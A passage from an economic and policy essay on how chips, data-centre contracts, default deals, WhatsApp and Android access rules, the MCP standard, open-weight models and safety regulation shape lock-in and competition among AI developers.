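|---|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | Decades | Full | Full |
| Building, cooling and wiring | 15 to 30 years, with refits | High if the racks draw similar power | Full |
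| GPUs and TPUs | About 5 or 6 years | None | High, though some designs run slowly |
| Chips built only for transformers | About 5 or 6 years | None | Low |
| Code tuned for CUDA | As long as Nvidia's new chips can run it | Low without rewriting | Partial |

Buildings are less flexible than the table suggests, because they are designed for a certain density of computing. Racks in older data centres often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while one of Nvidia's current racks draws about 142. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that many existing data centres could not take such racks without extensive refits. A 200-megawatt campus has room for about 1,170 of them. If a rival's racks took up the same floor space but drew 40 kilowatts each, they would use only 47 megawatts in total, leaving more than two-thirds of the campus's capacity idle. Rivals can avoid this by designing racks to suit existing buildings,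 but then Nvidia's choices partly determine their designs.

The chips built only for transformers could matter more for AI as a whole. Patel and Singh mention two start-ups that are designing them, Etched and d-Matrix. These chips would give customers an alternative to Nvidia, but a customer who had filled a building with them would have a strong reason to keep using transformers until the chips wore out. Nvidia's GPUs already run hybrids and diffusion models, so more competition among chip makers could make it harder to change architecture. The start-ups are still small, however, and a customer who expects architectures to change would be foolish to buy many of their chips.

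### How a contract can outlast a chip

Contracts can keep a customer on an old technology after the equipment itself no longer gives it a reason to stay. Many of the commitments the Fed counted are take-or-pay, so the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. Suppose a developer has agreed to pay $10 billion a year for GPU capacity until 2032, and in 2029 a rival offers the same capacity for $6 billion. If the developer switched, it would pay $16 billion a year, because it would still owe the original $10 billion. It therefore stays until 2032 unless the rival offers its capacity almost free.

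Growth limits how much a contract locks in a developer, because the developer can give all its new work to a rival supplier. If its computing needs doubled every year and only the original capacity were under contract, the contract would cover half of its computing after one year and an eighth after three. Transit companies did not grow like this outside the war years, so one round of replacement could determine which vehicles a city used for decades. If AI spending stopped growing, old contracts would restrict developers much more than they do now.

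The Ohio exclusivity differs because it covers the site through several generations of equipment. Nvidia describes the campus as a long-lived asset that owners can refit repeatedly with its new systems. The exclusivity prevents OpenAI from holding an open contest between chip makers at each refit, perhaps in 2033 and again in 2038. Nvidia has sold the replacements in advance, much as Phillips sold fuel for buses that NCL had not yet bought. If a replacement tenant also had to use Nvidia's systems, as seems likely from the way the companies describe the site, the restriction could survive OpenAI's failure. OpenAI could still delay refitting, or threaten to put its next campus elsewhere unless Nvidia relaxed the terms.

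### How much money is at stake

Five big cloud companies spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. By his estimate, the American build-out will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railway, electricity or highway booms took.

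Companies that have promised this much have a strong interest in AI continuing to need large data centres. They would lose a great deal if a new kind of model did the same work with a tenth of the computing and demand didn't grow to fill the gap. They might be slow to adopt it, or price their spare capacity so low that few customers switched. A company without such commitments would have good reason to use the new model at once, and its lower costs would force the others to follow.

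A crash would weaken the control of whoever financed the buildings. The Fed warned that the largest technology firms might have to absorb losses in a downturn, and Fed governor Michael Barr said that investors would find it hard to tell where the risk lay. If developers defaulted on their leases, lenders and guarantors would want new tenants quickly and would have little reason to care whose chips those tenants used, except where an exclusive contract still applied. After the telecoms crash, other companies bought unused fibre-optic cable cheaply and ran their own services over it. Empty data centres with working grid connections would be worth at least as much to a chip maker that had not found its own sites as the cable was to those companies.

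## Can leading developers lock in how AI is delivered and used?

Companies that own a phone system, a messaging app or an office suite can favor their own AI over rivals' for years, and some already do. Developers that mainly sell models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are less able to hold on to customers, who can move most of their work elsewhere. Open-weight models also limit what these developers can charge for anything but their newest capabilities. American and European authorities have ordered Google and Meta to give rival assistants more room to compete, but both companies are appealing, and the biggest changes to Android phones are not due until 2027.

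### Who runs the model?

Most people use AI through a hosted assistant such as ChatGPT, an app or website whose model runs on the developer's servers. Businesses also connect their own software to these models through a programming interface (API), usually paying per token. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. Other AI, such as Google's Gemini on Android phones or Microsoft's Copilot in Word, is built into software people already have. Agents carry out tasks across several services, for example by checking a calendar and then booking a table.

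| Way of delivering AI | Who can change or withdraw it | What a user gives up by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant | The developer | Saved chats, remembered details, habits |
| API | The developer | Instructions tuned and tested for one model |
| Open-weight model | Nobody, once others have copied it | The work of setting it up |
| Built into a phone or office software | The software's owner | Convenience, and easy access to other apps |
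| Agent across services | The developer and each service | Connections and permissions |

The ties to cloud and chip suppliers bind the developers more than their customers. Customers get tied in other ways.

### Paying to be the default

A default is the product a device uses unless its owner picks another. Suppose 100 people buy a phone, and 60 of them keep whichever assistant comes with it. Of the other 40, 15 prefer assistant A and 25 prefer B. A gets 75 users if it is the default but only 15 if B is, even though people's tastes are the same in both cases, as in the example of street rules and driving.

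Google paid other companies to make its search engine the default, including $20 billion to Apple in 2022 alone. The federal judge Amit Mehta found that its contracts with browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks covered half of the search market. The partners renewed these contracts without seriously considering other search engines. Being the default can also improve a product. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) quotes Mehta's finding that Microsoft's Bing gets extra searches as the default in the Edge browser on Windows computers, and that these have helped Microsoft make it nearly as good as Google.

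In September 2025 Judge Mehta banned Google's exclusive deals for the Gemini app as well as for search (Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025, *Judge rules Google must share some search data*). Chatbots had hardly featured in the 2023 trial, but by 2025 Mehta saw them as a possible threat to Google's dominance and wanted to stop Google using "the same anticompetitive playbook" on them. Google itself had proposed extending the ban to AI. AI companies that plan to compete in search can also get some of Google's search data and show Google's results for up to five years while they build their own index. The final judgment of December 2025 set up a six-year framework, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

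But Google can still pay to be the default, provided its partners can choose again every year. Mehta rejected the government's request to ban these payments. He agreed that a ban might help competition but feared it would hurt the companies that receive the money, and he thought AI companies were better placed to compete than existing search engines. That may be true of OpenAI, but a start-up can't outbid Google. The government and a group of states said in February 2026 that they would appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). In May, Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing order during the appeal because it was still months from taking effect, but he left Google free to ask again (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026)). When the government filed its brief in October, the appeals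 court had not set a date for oral argument.

The government did not have to prove that Google would have lost its lead without the deals, because the appeals court in the Microsoft case had held a generation earlier that nobody can confidently reconstruct how a product would have developed otherwise. Mehta found only that the deals "significantly contributed" to Google's monopoly. The case, like the conviction over National City Lines, is therefore good evidence of what the company did and weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise, though it is much stronger evidence about the outcome than the bus case was. The government asks why Google paid $26 billion a year for defaults if its rivals had no chance of winning them, and Google presumably thought the payments made a difference. They may have changed Apple's plans, since Mehta found that the money discouraged Apple from launching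 its own search engine.

ChatGPT is strong evidence that a product can succeed without being the default. It gained hundreds of millions of users before any leading phone maker built it into its phones, even though Google controlled Android. Defaults matter most when products are about equally good, and in early 2023 Google had nothing comparable.

### Meta closes WhatsApp to other chatbots

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the interface businesses use to talk to customers on WhatsApp, barring other companies from offering general-purpose assistants there from January 2026. Shops could still run customer-service bots because, as The Decoder explained, the ban covered only cases where the AI itself was the product. That left Meta AI as the only general assistant in the app.

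The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let its rivals back in for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, said that competitors could not afford it (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Even a small fee can work as a ban. If a hypothetical free assistant earns 30 cents a month from a typical user and sends that user 60 answers, a fee of one cent an answer costs it 60 cents, so it loses 30 cents a month on that user.

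On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) notes that this was only its second such order under the current rules. The order can last until June 2029, while the investigation continues. It rests on a finding that Meta seems "at first sight" to have broken the law, a lower standard than a final decision requires. Ribera argued for acting early because the market might have tipped by the time the investigation ended. The civil judgment against National City Lines, by comparison, came fifteen years after Phillips signed its supply contract.

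Meta also made a fair complaint when it told the Associated Press that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other giants use for free a product that many European companies pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta appealed in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The full decision came out in October, and MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified shutting them out.

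More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025). At about that time, OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users overall. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that WhatsApp was a useful extra for OpenAI. It probably mattered far more to small assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which few people would think to look for in an app store. Meta could therefore do much more to stop a new rival from growing than to stop OpenAI.

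### What an assistant can do on a phone

Google's control of Android may give it more power over rival AI assistants than Meta gets from controlling WhatsApp, because an assistant that can't reach the rest of the phone is less useful. Android users can install a rival to Gemini, but until now they could not activate it by voice while the phone was locked, or have it order food through a delivery app in the background. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones.

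On 16 July 2026 the European Commission told Google to open eleven such features to other AI services, free of charge, on every maker's Android devices. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets duties for the largest platforms. The features, listed in the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, include the wake word, reading what is on the screen, and operating other apps. Google has until 1 August 2027 to open most of them, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. When Google adds a new function to one of these features for its own assistant, it must offer that function to rivals at the same time.

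A second decision on the same day made chatbots that offer search eligible to receive Google's search data starting in January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026)).

Phone makers may still choose which assistant comes preinstalled, and sell that place. So the Android decision should make rivals better for people who look for them, but it does little about the 60% of buyers who keep the default. By August 2027, Gemini will also have had years of better access, and some users will have formed habits. EU rules could make competition between assistants fairer but leave Europeans with less capable ones if companies hold features back. Apple has blamed the rules for delaying its new AI version of Siri in Europe, an accusation the Commission rejected in June, according to Agence Europe.

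### Chats, memories and working habits

When Meta's ban took effect, people who had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp could keep their conversations by linking their phone number to a ChatGPT account, but Copilot users had no such option. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT to exit WhatsApp after Meta policy change* reported that WhatsApp did not support exporting the chats. Whether users could keep their history when they left depended on arrangements between two companies.

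Stored data should tie users to a provider less in AI than in older software. A company that changes its accounting system has to convert its records to a new format, while a new AI assistant can read old chats as plain text. Knowledge that users never wrote down is harder to transfer, such as how to phrase a request so that a particular model gets it right.

Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that AI agents are creating new path dependencies in software. Agents now plan their next job using specifications, tests and records of past work, which used to be documents for people. The more of this material an agent has produced and learned to work with, the more a company loses by replacing the agent. That seems right for records that only one supplier's tools can use, but another supplier's agent could use a plain-English specification just as well.

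In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of technical leaders said they had changed their main model supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had dropped from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25%, and that Anthropic had overtaken it.

Both can be true because the market was growing so fast. If it tripled over that period and OpenAI kept every customer it had, its old business would be only 17% of the market, and it would reach 25% by winning one in eight of the new jobs. OpenAI could lose its lead while keeping its customers because, as with long-term computing contracts, they could leave their existing work where it was and put new work somewhere else.

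### A common connector for agents

An agent that books tables or files expenses has to connect to the restaurant's system or the accounting software. Connecting five assistants to 1,000 services takes 5,000 connectors if each pair needs its own. With a shared standard, each assistant and each service needs only one, for a total of 1,005. Without a standard, services would write connectors for the biggest assistant first, which would give it the kind of increasing returns that Arthur described.

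Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to other services, in November 2024. A service runs a small program, called an MCP server, that gives any assistant a list of what the service can do and passes on the assistant's requests. A year later there were more than 10,000 public servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all supported the protocol, according to the summary *Donating the Model Context Protocol and Establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

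On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave its protocol, MCP, to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, rather than trying to keep control of it. The payments company Block contributed its agent, goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a plain text file that tells any coding agent how to work on a project (Agentic AI Foundation (2025)). AGENTS.md makes it easier to replace one company's agent with another's.

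The Agentic AI Foundation is neutral in that no one company runs it, but the large companies have the most say. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, lists eight founding members that paid $350,000 each: Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stack reported that in return they get influence over the foundation's strategy, its budget and which new projects it accepts. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol*, the protocol's existing maintainers would stay on. By early 2026 the foundation had announced 97 more members, which suggests that outsiders thought it worth joining.

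Sony also offered its video format to its rivals, who turned it down. Anthropic's rivals accepted MCP, probably because adopting an open protocol required little of them and gave Anthropic no fee or veto. A rival assistant can use the same 10,000 servers from its first day, which is close to the "fully compatible" row of the table on newcomers. But MCP doesn't oblige any service to let an assistant in. A company that runs both an assistant and a popular service can support the protocol and still keep rival assistants out of that service, much as Meta did with WhatsApp.

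### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models limit how far leading developers can lock customers in. As of late 2026, the best open models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. If a closed model can do a new job that open ones can't, its developer can charge a high price for it, but only until the open models catch up. To keep charging that price for longer, the developer would need some other way to stop customers from switching.

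The effect on prices was clearest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1. In June OpenAI cut the price of o1's successor, o3, by 80%. Competition among the American developers and cheaper computing would have lowered prices anyway, so DeepSeek was not the only cause. But anyone with enough chips could run R1, so neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek could push the price back up.

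Developers use open models much less than these prices would suggest. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models, and found in late 2025 that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens at roughly six times the price of open ones. They estimated that users across the whole market could have saved about $25 billion that year by switching wherever an open model was both cheaper and better. Chinese open-weight models still grew quickly on OpenRouter, from about 1% of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

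OpenRouter's customers can usually change models by editing one line of code, so lock-in probably doesn't explain why they would still pay six times as much for closed models. More likely, they trust those models on difficult work that benchmarks miss, or don't want to explain to their own customers why they use a Chinese model. Some may not have compared the alternatives. The data also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, so open models' true share could be higher.

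Open models will stay current only if developers keep publishing new ones. Nobody can withdraw the models already released, but they would seem outdated within a year or so if Alibaba and DeepSeek kept their next models private. Leading American developers do publish some smaller open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemma family. Few people will download and set up a model themselves, so open models also need a way onto ordinary devices. The Android decision helps because it lets other companies install models on a phone on the same terms as Google's and share them with other apps.

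### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

A firm that can't lock in customers itself may get a government to do it. Critics of AI regulation, including many start-up investors and open-source developers, argue that licences and safety duties would favour the firms that already lead. The cost of testing, audits and lawyers is largely fixed. If it came to $3 million a year, it would take 0.03% of revenue from a developer with $10 billion and 20% from a start-up with $15 million. Liability bonds drove most jitneys off the streets in the same way. Critics also point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models.

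Supporters reply that the hazards are real. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because their publisher can't monitor users or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. A rule can address a real hazard and still help incumbents. Jitneys, for example, did have accidents, and injured passengers needed compensation.

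The laws passed so far mostly spare small firms. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general models on those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and excuses open-weight models below that threshold from some of the paperwork. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies above 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million of revenue. The $30 million training run in the earlier example would use about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones. At the same prices, reaching California's threshold would cost around $170 million, and a company that can afford that can also afford $3 million for compliance. But the compute thresholds don't rise as computing gets cheaper, so they will eventually cover smaller developers.

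Leading developers have not generally lobbied for strict rules. While Altman was calling for regulation in public, OpenAI was telling European officials that general models like its own should not automatically count as high-risk, according to documents that *Time* published in June 2023. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a strict Californian bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. After the bill was amended, Anthropic decided that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest models. Anthropic supported another Californian bill, SB 53, the next year, and in 2026 gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a rival group that opposes strict state laws.

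This doesn't settle what the rules would do, since a firm may fight a law that costs it money even if the law would hurt its rivals more. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leading developers as a group are using safety rules to keep others out, because they don't agree on what they want.

The critics' better evidence concerns open-weight models. An early version of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which is impossible once others have copied a model. Legislators later limited the duty to copies the developer controls. Without that change, the bill could have ended open release of the largest models in California, even if that was not its purpose. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the US government to consider banning models from Chinese producers, and described DeepSeek as state-controlled. Some of its concerns, such as Beijing's access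 to users' data, apply much more to DeepSeek's own app than to a copy of the model running on an American company's servers. Hidden flaws in the model itself are a more serious worry, though testing could catch some of them. Several American states barred DeepSeek's app from government devices that year, a far narrower measure than banning the models.

Google may soon have a more direct chance to use safety against its rivals. The Commission let it set security and privacy conditions for five of the eleven Android features, including the one that lets an assistant operate other apps. A malicious assistant with that power could read a user's messages or spend their money. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the change for giving back to Google some of the discretion that the Commission's April draft had taken away. Independent certifiers will judge each application within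 four weeks, and Google may not add commercial conditions. Google has to publish its draft terms by 1 February 2027, and its rivals can comment on them before they become final in May.
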